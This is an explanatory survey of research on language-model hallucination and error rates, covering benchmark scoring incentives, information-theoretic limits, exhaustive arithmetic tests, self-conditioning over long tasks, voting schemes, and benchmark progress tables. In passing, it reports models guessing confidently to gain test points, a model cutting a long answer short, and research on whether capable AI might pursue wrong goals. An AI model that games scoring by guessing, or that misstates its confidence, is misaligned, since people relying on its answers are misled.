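Models can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, but they still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so declining never scores better than guessing.

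Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and would guess 4 of the other 40 correctly. It scores 60 if it declines those 40 and 64 if it guesses. If the grader deducts a point for each wrong answer, guessing scores 64 − 36 = 28, while declining still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

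"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 (the paper gives 2), and 9 at t = 0.9. The paper recommends adding this rule to established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every prominent leaderboard still rewards guessing.

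The mathematics establishes only the best strategy for someone taking such a test. Developers' pursuit of test scores could plausibly explain hallucinations in their products, but Kalai and colleagues do not test this explanation by training one model under each rule.

### The reliability ceiling

Declining helps when a model lacks a fact. Another kind of error arises when the request itself does not determine the answer. Majumdar measures this with the reliability ceiling introduced in the previous section, which he defines as

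R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

Majumdar proves that a model's output cannot carry more information about the correct answer Y than the input X does. That information, I(X; Y), is the amount by which seeing X reduces H(Y), the initial uncertainty about Y. The proof applies to models of any size or design, because processing the input cannot add information about Y.

Majumdar splits the shortfall, 1 − R*, into two parts. The resolvable gap arises when the input lacks information that exists elsewhere, such as a customer's records. Retrieval, better instructions or a clarifying question can close it. The subjective gap comes from matters with no fixed answer, such as a reader's taste, and added context doesn't remove it. He places factual questions and medical diagnosis in the resolvable class, and creative writing and open-ended advice in the subjective one.

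A model that has to enter one of eight equally likely product codes starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. If the customer's message narrows the choice to two codes, it removes 2 of those bits, so a model that sees only the message can resolve at most 67% of the uncertainty. If the order history would show which of the two codes is right, giving the model that history would let it resolve the remaining third.

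However, the best possible accuracy without that history is 50%, not 67%. If there were 1,024 codes and the message again narrowed them to two, the ceiling would be 90% and the best accuracy would still be 50%. The ceiling is therefore a share of information, and a deployer cannot convert it directly into an accuracy or a number of nines. Majumdar also gives a direct lower bound on the failure rate, but it is weak where the last few errors matter. In both versions of this example the bound is at most zero, although half the answers must be wrong. He notes that it is trivial for tasks whose output is nearly determined.

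The proof also assumes that the model has no access to the missing context. That assumption is reasonable for a customer's private records but not for published facts, because a model can store those in its parameters during training. The ceiling therefore does not rule out improvement through scale on published facts.

Majumdar derives a scaling law from the same framework:

L(N, D) = max(A / N^α, B / D^β) + H(Y|X)

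The larger of the first two terms dominates, so performance depends on whichever is scarcer, parameters N or training data D. The last term, the irreducible loss, splits into a resolvable and a subjective part, as the ceiling does. More parameters and data reduce neither part, but more context reduces the resolvable part.

The exponents depend on patterns in how an output's tokens relate to one another. Majumdar ranks these patterns from strongest to weakest. The constants ν and μ describe how quickly the patterns' strength and their usefulness for prediction, respectively, fall along the ranking. The exponents are β = (μ − 1) / ν and α = (μ − 1) / (d(ν + 1)), where d describes how parameters translate into capacity.

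He assumes that both declines follow power laws, so the derivation explains the power law in loss by assuming power laws elsewhere. It also uses three free constants to fit two exponents. The re-estimated Chinchilla exponents have a ratio α/β of 0.95, which fits d = 1 and ν of about 19. The original exponents have a ratio of 1.19, which would require d below 1, meaning capacity grows faster than the number of parameters. The theory is compatible with the newer fit but did not predict it.

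Majumdar compares top benchmark scores as a rough check. On most writing benchmarks, the leading models' scores have converged well below the maximum, while on the mathematics benchmarks where scores have converged, the top ones are nearly perfect. Scores on ambiguous question-answering tests such as Natural Questions have also levelled off well short of perfect. A ceiling would produce this pattern, but so could label errors or a weakness common to current models. Majumdar acknowledges that the ceiling cannot be observed directly.

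### Undecidability, capacity and sample size

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that no architecture or amount of scale can eliminate hallucination. They first use diagonalisation, a method that goes back to Georg Cantor. Given any list of models that a computer could generate and a list of all possible inputs, they define the correct answer to the first input as something other than the first model's output, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's output, and so on. Every model on the list then fails on at least one input.

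The list can include models of every size and at every stage of training. But the "correct answers" are chosen only to differ from the models' outputs, and nobody needs a model to produce them. A program could multiply every pair of numbers correctly without contradicting the theorem, because the function the theorem constructs is not multiplication.

Mohsin and colleagues then claim that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but their proof has an error. It assigns input k to model k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so each model still has only one guaranteed failure. The claim is true, though, because assigning the inputs to models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on gives each model infinitely many guaranteed failures.

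The argument from undecidability concerns a real question, whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a model gave the wrong answer in only finitely many cases, a programmer could store the right answers to those cases in a table and use the model for the rest. This would solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable, so every model must be wrong in infinitely many cases.

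This proof requires the model to answer yes or no every time. A model allowed to abstain could answer "yes" after running the program until it stops, "no" after proving that the program loops forever, and "I don't know" otherwise. It would never be wrong, but it would abstain for infinitely many programs, which limits its usefulness.

The capacity argument is that a model of any fixed size cannot represent every function. A model that can be described in c bits is one of at most about 2^c, and there are far more ways than that to assign answers to long inputs. But almost all the assignments out of reach are random tables, while many useful functions, such as multiplication, have very short descriptions. A larger model can also store more. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each hold 16 trillion bits, and the birthdays of eight billion people, at about 8.5 bits each, would take less than half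 a percent of that, not counting the names. The main obstacle to learning them is that most never appear in the training data.

Mohsin and colleagues address that obstacle with an argument about sample size. They consider m unrelated yes-or-no facts and state that a learner needs on the order of (m / ε²) × log(m / δ) examples to keep its error below ε on all of them with confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For a million facts, 1% error and 99% confidence, this is about 184 billion examples, up to a constant factor. But their proof uses a formula for how many examples are enough, so it doesn't show that this many are necessary. If the examples are correct and equally likely to cover any fact, a learner that memorises them needs about 18 million to have a 99% chance of seeing every fact. The number of examples still has to grow with the number of facts, but the extra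 factor of 10,000 is unnecessary.

They cite measurements that fit this weaker conclusion. GPT-4's factual precision was above 90% for very well-known people and below 40% for obscure ones, although the paper's text and figure use different cut-offs for obscurity.

### Whether worst-case proofs matter for ordinary work

A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail on a negligible share of the requests it receives. For example, if it fails only on programs longer than anyone will write, its users will never see a failure. Deployers need to know the failure rate on real requests, and the proofs from diagonalisation, undecidability and capacity don't provide it. The proofs do show that no model can answer every possible question correctly, but they show the same for every other computer program.

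The singleton bound is more relevant because it gives an error rate on questions drawn from the same distribution as the training data. It applies to common requests, such as those for a date, a citation or a detail about a little-known company. It doesn't apply to a model that declines to answer or looks the fact up. The reliability ceiling matters for underspecified requests, which are also common.

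None of these results explains why GPT-5.2 multiplied 127 by 82 incorrectly. The question determines the answer, the task is decidable, and a short program solves it. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, the error comes from a poor model of the task, and they give no reason why a better one could not remove it.

### Factual errors across model generations

According to the theory, a model can make fewer factual errors by storing more facts or by declining more often. *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, lets us separate the two. It contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The test's index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5. The company defines the hallucination rate as the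 share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model with a rate of 90% therefore gives a wrong answer to nine out of ten of the questions it fails to answer correctly, not to 90% of all questions.

Any two of accuracy, index and hallucination rate determine the third. The table lists the models in order of release and shows what each did with all the questions, calculated from this relationship.

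| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 59% | about 38% | about 3% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 63% | about 19% | about 18% | 51% |

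The Gemini figures and GPT-5.5's accuracy and index come from Artificial Analysis. The rate for Opus 4.7 comes from the commentator karozieminski, who quotes the same test. For the two newest OpenAI models, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the hallucination rates and a 4-point rise in accuracy. The other figures for those two models are based on the assumption that Astra's index at maximum effort matches the 43 to 44 it scored at two other settings.

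The largest drops in wrong answers came mostly from models declining to answer more often. From Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, wrong answers fell by 18 points and correct answers fell by one. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, wrong answers fell by about 19 points. If Astra had guessed as readily as Sol, its extra knowledge would have reduced wrong answers by only about 4 points.

Models also answered more questions correctly. The highest accuracy on this version of the test rose from 56% for Gemini 3 Pro to 67% for Claude Fable 5.1, and Artificial Analysis recorded 61% for Claude Opus 5 in between. But greater knowledge does not guarantee fewer errors. Fable 5.1's accuracy was 21 percentage points higher than Opus 4.7's, but it declined to answer so much less often that its share of wrong answers was also 4 points higher. The two models belong to different product lines, so this does not compare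 successive versions.

Small differences in the table mean little. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave Gemini 3 Pro an index of 13 soon after the test's launch, but the later leaderboard gives it 16.

Anthropic's own figures show a similar gain in knowledge. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of 100 difficult factual questions correctly without web search, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong.

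A low hallucination rate alone does not show that a model is useful. MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The penalty for wrong answers also affects which model looks best. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table. On this version, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of its answers right and about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. If each wrong answer loses one point, Carbon leads by 54 to 46. If it loses nine points, the penalty for a 90% threshold, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable about −130, although a model told of that penalty in advance might decline more often.

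These comparisons are between model generations, so they do not isolate the effect of scale. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's high accuracy might come from its size, which Elon Musk put at 3 trillion parameters, but other developers do not publish the figures needed to check this. Extra inference compute does not reliably make a model more cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reads that model's system card as showing that, at higher effort, the model often gives a wrong answer where it would otherwise have said "I don't know".

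Letting a model look up missing facts reduces errors without requiring it to store more facts or decline more questions. According to OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2, as quoted in *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), up to 10.9% of responses contained incorrect information without web browsing, compared with 5.8% with it. Browsing roughly halved the errors, as we would expect if many of them came from facts the model lacked but could look up. Kalai and colleagues warn that the model still has an incentive to guess when a search finds nothing, and that search may not help with miscalculations.

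## Controlled experiments on simple tasks

Miscalculations are easier to study than missing facts, because a tester can generate every problem up to a given size and check each answer with a short program. Researchers have done this with multiplication, running sums and children's puzzles. Ambiguous questions, obscure facts and label errors can't explain failures on such tasks. Some experiments also compare models of different sizes within one family, which comes close to testing scaling in the strict sense.

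### Testing every problem up to a given size

Sato calls his measure the zero-error horizon. The tester fixes the model, the prompt and a definition of problem size, then gives the model every problem of size 1, every problem of size 2, and so on until it makes a mistake. If T_n is the set of all problems of size n or less, and C is the set of problems the model answers correctly, then

horizon = the largest n for which every problem in T_n is also in C

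For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two factors. GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 15,876 problems with factors up to 126 and made its first error at size 127.

| Task | Measure of size | GPT-5.2's horizon | Example of a failure at the next size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Larger factor | 126 | 127 × 82 = 10314 (correct: 10414) |
| Parity: is the number of 1s odd or even? | Length of the string | 4 | Called the number of 1s in 11000 odd |
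| Balanced parentheses | Length of the string | 10 | Accepted an unbalanced 11-character string |
| Graph colouring: fewest colours so that linked nodes differ | Number of nodes | 4 | Gave 3 for a graph that needs 2 |

The parentheses error is the most surprising, because a string with an odd number of characters can never be balanced.

Exhaustive testing finds errors that a sample would probably miss. Suppose 127 × 82 were GPT-5.2's only error among the 16,129 multiplication problems with factors up to 127. Its accuracy would be 99.994%, and a random sample of 1,000 problems would miss the error 94% of the time.

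The measure has two practical drawbacks. A single error on a small problem lowers the horizon to just below that problem's size, however well the model does elsewhere, though Sato considers this sensitivity useful in an alarm. The number of problems also grows quickly with size, doubling with every added character for parity. He made the search up to about ten times faster on open models by reusing computation for text that the problems share, but he expects the growth to make this approach impractical as models improve.

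### Multiplication from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Sato ran the same test on seven Qwen2.5 models of increasing size. He gave each model all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99 and measured its horizon with five differently worded prompts.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Errors | Errors that are near misses | Horizon, main prompt | Horizon, range over five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 55.0% | 4,412 | 58% | 0 | 0–10 |
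| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 2,360 | 78% | 20 | 10–20 |
| 3 billion | 79.3% | 2,032 | 76% | 15 | 9–15 |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 668 | 84% | 22 | 21–22 |
| 14 billion | 97.1% | 287 | 87% | 26 | 26–43 |
| 32 billion | 98.6% | 140 | 86% | 33 | 33–46 |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 141 | 90% | 42 | 40–45 |

Increasing model size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters cut errors by a factor of about 32, but increasing it further to 72 billion did not cut them at all. If errors had kept falling at their earlier average rate, the largest model would have made about 71 errors instead of 141. This is consistent with errors starting to level off at a floor, but one pair of models cannot establish that.

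A small difference between two horizons means little, because a horizon depends on where the smallest failing problem happens to lie. The two largest models have the same accuracy but horizons of 33 and 42, which Sato takes as a sign of progress that accuracy does not show. His own prompt test makes this doubtful, because the 32-billion model reached 46 and the 72-billion model only 40 when told "You are a calculator". The 14-billion model made twice as many errors as the 72-billion one, yet its horizon was at least as high on three of the five prompts. The lowest horizon over the five prompts, which Sato recommends for critical uses, rises more steadily with size.

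The kind of error changes too. The smallest model answered 2 for 1 × 1. The 1.5-billion model answered 42, the product of 2 and 21, for 1 × 21. The 32-billion model answered 1006 instead of 986 for 34 × 29, as a person might after a slip in carrying. A near miss in the table is an answer that is off by a multiple of 10, up to 100, so its last digit is correct. Near misses fell from 2,569 in the smallest model to 127 in the largest, but their share of all errors rose from 58% to 90%. Checking whether an answer is roughly the right size would catch few near misses.

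Sato concludes that larger models rely less on remembered products and more on a procedure like long multiplication. One piece of evidence is that small models do better on products that appear often in a large collection of web text. The correlation between frequency and correctness falls from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest.

Part of that fall is a statistical artefact, because a model that makes few errors leaves little variation to correlate. If no two problems are equally frequent, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.86 for the smallest model or 0.21 for the largest. As a share of those maximums, the correlation falls from 31% to 18%, a much smaller fall that still supports Sato. He also fitted a regression to all seven models and found that carrying hurts the larger ones relatively more, as we would expect if they calculate and sometimes slip.

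In these tests, the model must answer immediately, without written working or a calculator. Written reasoning does not always help. In January 2026, Sato found that GPT-5.2-Thinking, the reasoning version, often failed on a parentheses string in the web interface, though he gives no failure rate. With a calculator, a model could avoid the multiplication errors, but he points out that it may answer a small problem itself instead of calling the tool. The GPT-5.2 results are for one version from December 2025, and OpenAI has since released newer models, so a deployer would have to repeat the test on the model and prompt in use.

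### Running sums and the effect of earlier mistakes

A model that can do a step once may still fail when it has to repeat it. Sinha and colleagues designed a task to isolate this problem. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no outside knowledge, and it does not have to plan, because the user supplies the words in order.

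Every Qwen3 and Gemma3 model tested, except the two with 4 billion parameters, was almost perfect on the first turn. The larger models' longer runs therefore reflect greater reliability on a step that the smaller models could already do. But even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Its accuracy therefore averaged at most 95.5% per turn, well below its first-turn accuracy.

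The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation, from the model's own mistakes building up in it, or both. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by writing false histories, in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measuring its accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model properly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

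When the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, but scale largely fixed this, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, even in those large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes, and that larger models may be better at picking up such patterns.

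Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations, but their experiment does not distinguish between them. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may handle each turn independently.

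They also tried several remedies that did not require a differently trained model:

- Asking ordinary models to write out their working did not stop earlier errors from lowering accuracy.
- Asking models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and they failed sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.
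- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably. This works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs, which is not true of most work.
- Taking a majority vote among several answers on each turn helped only slightly.

The running sum is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated agent failures on three more realistic tests. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) resemble self-conditioning. They acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct is subjective here. An agent may also repeat a useless search for reasons other than self-conditioning.

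### How many steps fit into one answer

Reasoning also lets a model do more steps before it replies. Sinha and colleagues gave models lists of words all at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters managed no more than six words. The reasoning models did far better. The last column below shows the failure rate per step, calculated from their results with the p^n formula.

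| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied failure rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 would score almost the same on a test of single additions, at 99.99% and 99.95%. On a long list, however, those accuracies would let GPT-5 add about five times as many numbers, on average, before making an error. The comparison does not show what caused the gap, because the models come from different developers and differ in training as well as size.

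Adding numbers is also an unusually easy sequential task, because a model could in principle add parts of the list separately and combine the results. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with multiplying chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which is harder to split up this way. Without reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again brought a large improvement.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

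These experiments help to settle an argument about what failures on long tasks mean. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers ran each puzzle 25 times at each level of difficulty and allowed most models up to 64,000 tokens.

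Shojaee and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on hard ones. As the puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues report that supplying an explicit algorithm did not help, and conclude that the models lack a general ability to solve planning problems.

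Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, raises three objections:

1. Some of the puzzles had no solution. River Crossing asks the player to ferry pairs of people over a river under certain rules, and it is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The test counted every attempt at these as a failure.
2. Models may stop because the list of moves is too long. In someone else's replication, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."
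3. Models can solve the Tower of Hanoi in another format. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

The first objection is decisive for those River Crossing results but doesn't apply to the other puzzles. The second is weaker than it looks, because at about ten tokens a move, a list for 12 disks fits within 64,000 tokens, yet most of the models collapsed before nine disks, where the list needs only about 5,000. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stop early by choice, but one quotation is not enough to establish how often that happened in Apple's runs. The third rests on what he calls preliminary tests with few trials. These tests show that the models can write down the algorithm, which is common in textbooks, but not that they can follow it for thousands of moves.

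A better explanation, from Sinha and colleagues, is that the models begin by following a correct plan and then make a mistake carrying it out. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate per move produces what looks like a sudden collapse.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
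| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

This explanation also fits the finding that supplying the algorithm did not help, because a model that already has the right plan gains little from receiving it again. A constant error rate does not explain the drop in reasoning near the collapse or the failures on puzzles with short solutions. Lawsen notes that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi is trivial to find, while Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, required the shortest solution, which can be very hard to find.

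So Apple's results are good evidence that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions, but only weak evidence that they could not reason. A deployer who needs every move to be right has the same problem whichever explanation is correct. The explanation does affect the remedy, because a deployer can avoid errors in carrying out a known procedure by writing a program or checking each step.

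### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied such a remedy to the same puzzle. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would have practically no chance of completing it in one attempt. Their system completed it without a mistake, using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write out long reasoning before it answers.

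The system works as follows:

1. It makes a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but none of the earlier history.
2. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The system discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It collects further replies for the same move until one answer has k more votes than any other. It accepts that answer and passes the new position to the next call.

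The strategy leaves the model very little to work out. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The number of votes needed follows from a simple argument. Suppose a reply is correct with probability p, and all wrong replies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that gives the correct answer a lead of k contains k more correct votes than wrong ones. If we swap correct and wrong in that sequence, the wrong answer wins, and the swapped sequence is less likely by a factor of (p / (1 − p))^k. The odds that the correct answer wins are therefore (p / (1 − p))^k to 1, which gives

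probability that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If each vote is correct 99.9% of the time, the odds that a step is correct are about a thousand to one when the winning answer needs a one-vote lead, a million to one with a two-vote lead and a billion to one with a three-vote lead. Over a million steps, a two-vote lead gives only a 37% chance of a perfect run, while a three-vote lead gives 99.9%.

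To complete s steps with probability t, the system needs

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p) / p), rounded up

The average number of votes per step is then about k / (2p − 1). The table shows the results of both formulas for the 20-disk puzzle with a target of 95%.

| Accuracy of one reply | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step | Calls for the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 | 3.2 million |
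| 99% | 4 | 4 | 4.3 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million |
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 220 million |

Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3. Because k grows only with the logarithm of s, the cost per step rises slowly as tasks get longer. On a single move, several small models were about as accurate as more expensive reasoning models, so the cheaper model was the better choice even with the cost of three votes included.

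Combining several moves in one call is much more expensive because two long replies rarely agree on every move. With m moves per call, the cost rises by a factor of roughly 1 / p^(m − 1). At p = 99%, that factor is 2.7 for 100 moves and about 23,000 for 1,000 moves.

### Why voting worked here

Voting barely helped with the running sums but worked very well on the puzzle. Differences in method could explain this. In the running-sum test, the model answered without reasoning and saw its previous totals, so a wrong total that won the vote stayed in view and could encourage more errors. In the puzzle, each call started with a clean prompt and the model wrote out some working. Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, whereas the accuracy of a model keeping a running sum fell from turn to turn.

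Voting also requires the correct answer to be more likely than any single wrong one. If a reply is correct only 40% of the time and the wrong replies agree, requiring a lead of three votes makes the system more consistent but lowers its accuracy to 23%. GPT-5.2 may have this problem with 127 × 82, since it gave the wrong product when it always chose the most probable token.

This problem nearly arose at step 10,241 of the puzzle, which took 18 votes, far more than any other step. In some replies, the model mistook the wrong end of a list for the top of a peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. These replies gave the same wrong move but described the resulting position in two different ways. The system compares whole answers, so the wrong votes were split between two candidates, and the correct answer eventually won.

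The formula assumes that steps are equally difficult and that replies fail independently, so steps like this are a serious threat. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 random steps twice and found none that failed both times. This is reassuring, but a sample of that size could easily miss a difficult step that occurs once in a hundred thousand. In the full run, more steps had two wrong answers in their first two votes than independence would predict, unless the system discarded long and badly formatted replies. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

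The method therefore suits a narrow class of work. Someone has to divide the task into small steps and give each call everything it needs. Correct answers have to match so that the system can count them, which is easy to arrange for a puzzle move but not for a paragraph or a design decision. To choose k, the developers also need to know how often a single reply is right, which they could measure in this puzzle by checking replies against known answers. When a task meets all these conditions, an ordinary program can often do the whole job, as it can here. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and present the puzzle as a test of execution, not a useful application.

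They also tried a more general version in which the model itself divides the task and votes on the divisions. With enough votes, it solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers to multiply, and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This suggests that smaller steps and voting can help with miscalculations of the kind Sato found, although multiplication is still a task that has one correct answer and divides neatly into parts.

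### Are the remaining errors random or systematic?

Voting removes random errors and leaves systematic ones, so its value depends on which kind a larger model makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same question at least 30 times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. The share of the error that comes from variance, which the researchers call error-incoherence, is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and approaches 1 if its mistakes have no pattern.

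With pass-or-fail grading, a task that a model passes with probability θ has an error of 1 − θ, which is the sum of bias², (1 − θ)², and variance, θ(1 − θ). The random share is 0% for the steady model from earlier, whose failures all fall on the same tasks, and 90% for the erratic model. Hägele and colleagues score programming tasks much like this, using the tests that each program passes. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version based on probabilities and report that other versions gave similar results.

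Hägele and colleagues tested how size affects error in Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. They measured each question's difficulty by the length of the largest model's reasoning on it. Total error fell with size at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the random share of the error also fell, so the remaining mistakes were more often the same mistake repeated. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed the same or rose, though the researchers describe that trend as noisy. Bias, the consistent part of the error, fell at a similar rate at all difficulty levels, but variance, the random part, fell much more slowly on hard questions.

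The random share of errors can rise even as random errors become less common. If scaling cuts bias² from 10 to 2 and variance from 10 to 5, the model makes fewer errors of both kinds, but the random share rises from 50% to 71%. Hägele and colleagues are mainly interested in whether a very capable AI would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, and they expect more of the erratic kind on hard tasks. For a deployer, the absolute amounts of each kind of error matter more than the random share.

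The length of the reasoning predicted the random share better than model size did. The random share rose with length for every reasoning model the researchers tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer half had a clearly higher random share, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Long reasoning on a hard question is therefore a sign that another attempt may give a different answer, but not that the answer is wrong. Among the puzzle replies, however, a long reply was about a hundred times as likely to be wrong as a short one.

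For most models, a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy and slightly lowered the random share of error. Averaging several answers lowered that share more. With o4-mini on difficult science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, so averaging 32 answers removes about 97% of it. Bias, the systematic part of the error, did not change.

On easy questions, repeated attempts probably help larger models least, because a larger share of their few remaining errors is systematic. Repeated attempts can help more on hard questions, provided they do no harm. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often cannot return to its starting point and try again. For example, a system cannot average 32 attempts to send a payment the way it can average 32 answers to a science question, because each attempt could move money.

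## Benchmarks: the last few percent and repeated runs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that lets researchers compare models on more varied work than running sums and disk puzzles. Benchmark scores are the best evidence that errors which look permanent can disappear within a year or two. The scores become hard to interpret as they approach 100%, because some answer keys contain errors.

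### Research mathematics, from 6% to 98%

Professional mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and an expert can need weeks to solve one. In July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best model, o4-mini, solved 6.3% of them and that most leading models solved none. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88%, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which cites the results table in the announcement. The best model's failure rate fell from 93.7% to 2.4% in 14 months, a factor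 of 39, or about 1.6 nines.

The test changed during those months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 correction that fixed 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven. Digital Applied reports that the correction raised all scores and left the rankings broadly the same, so it accounts for part of the rise from 38% to 88%.

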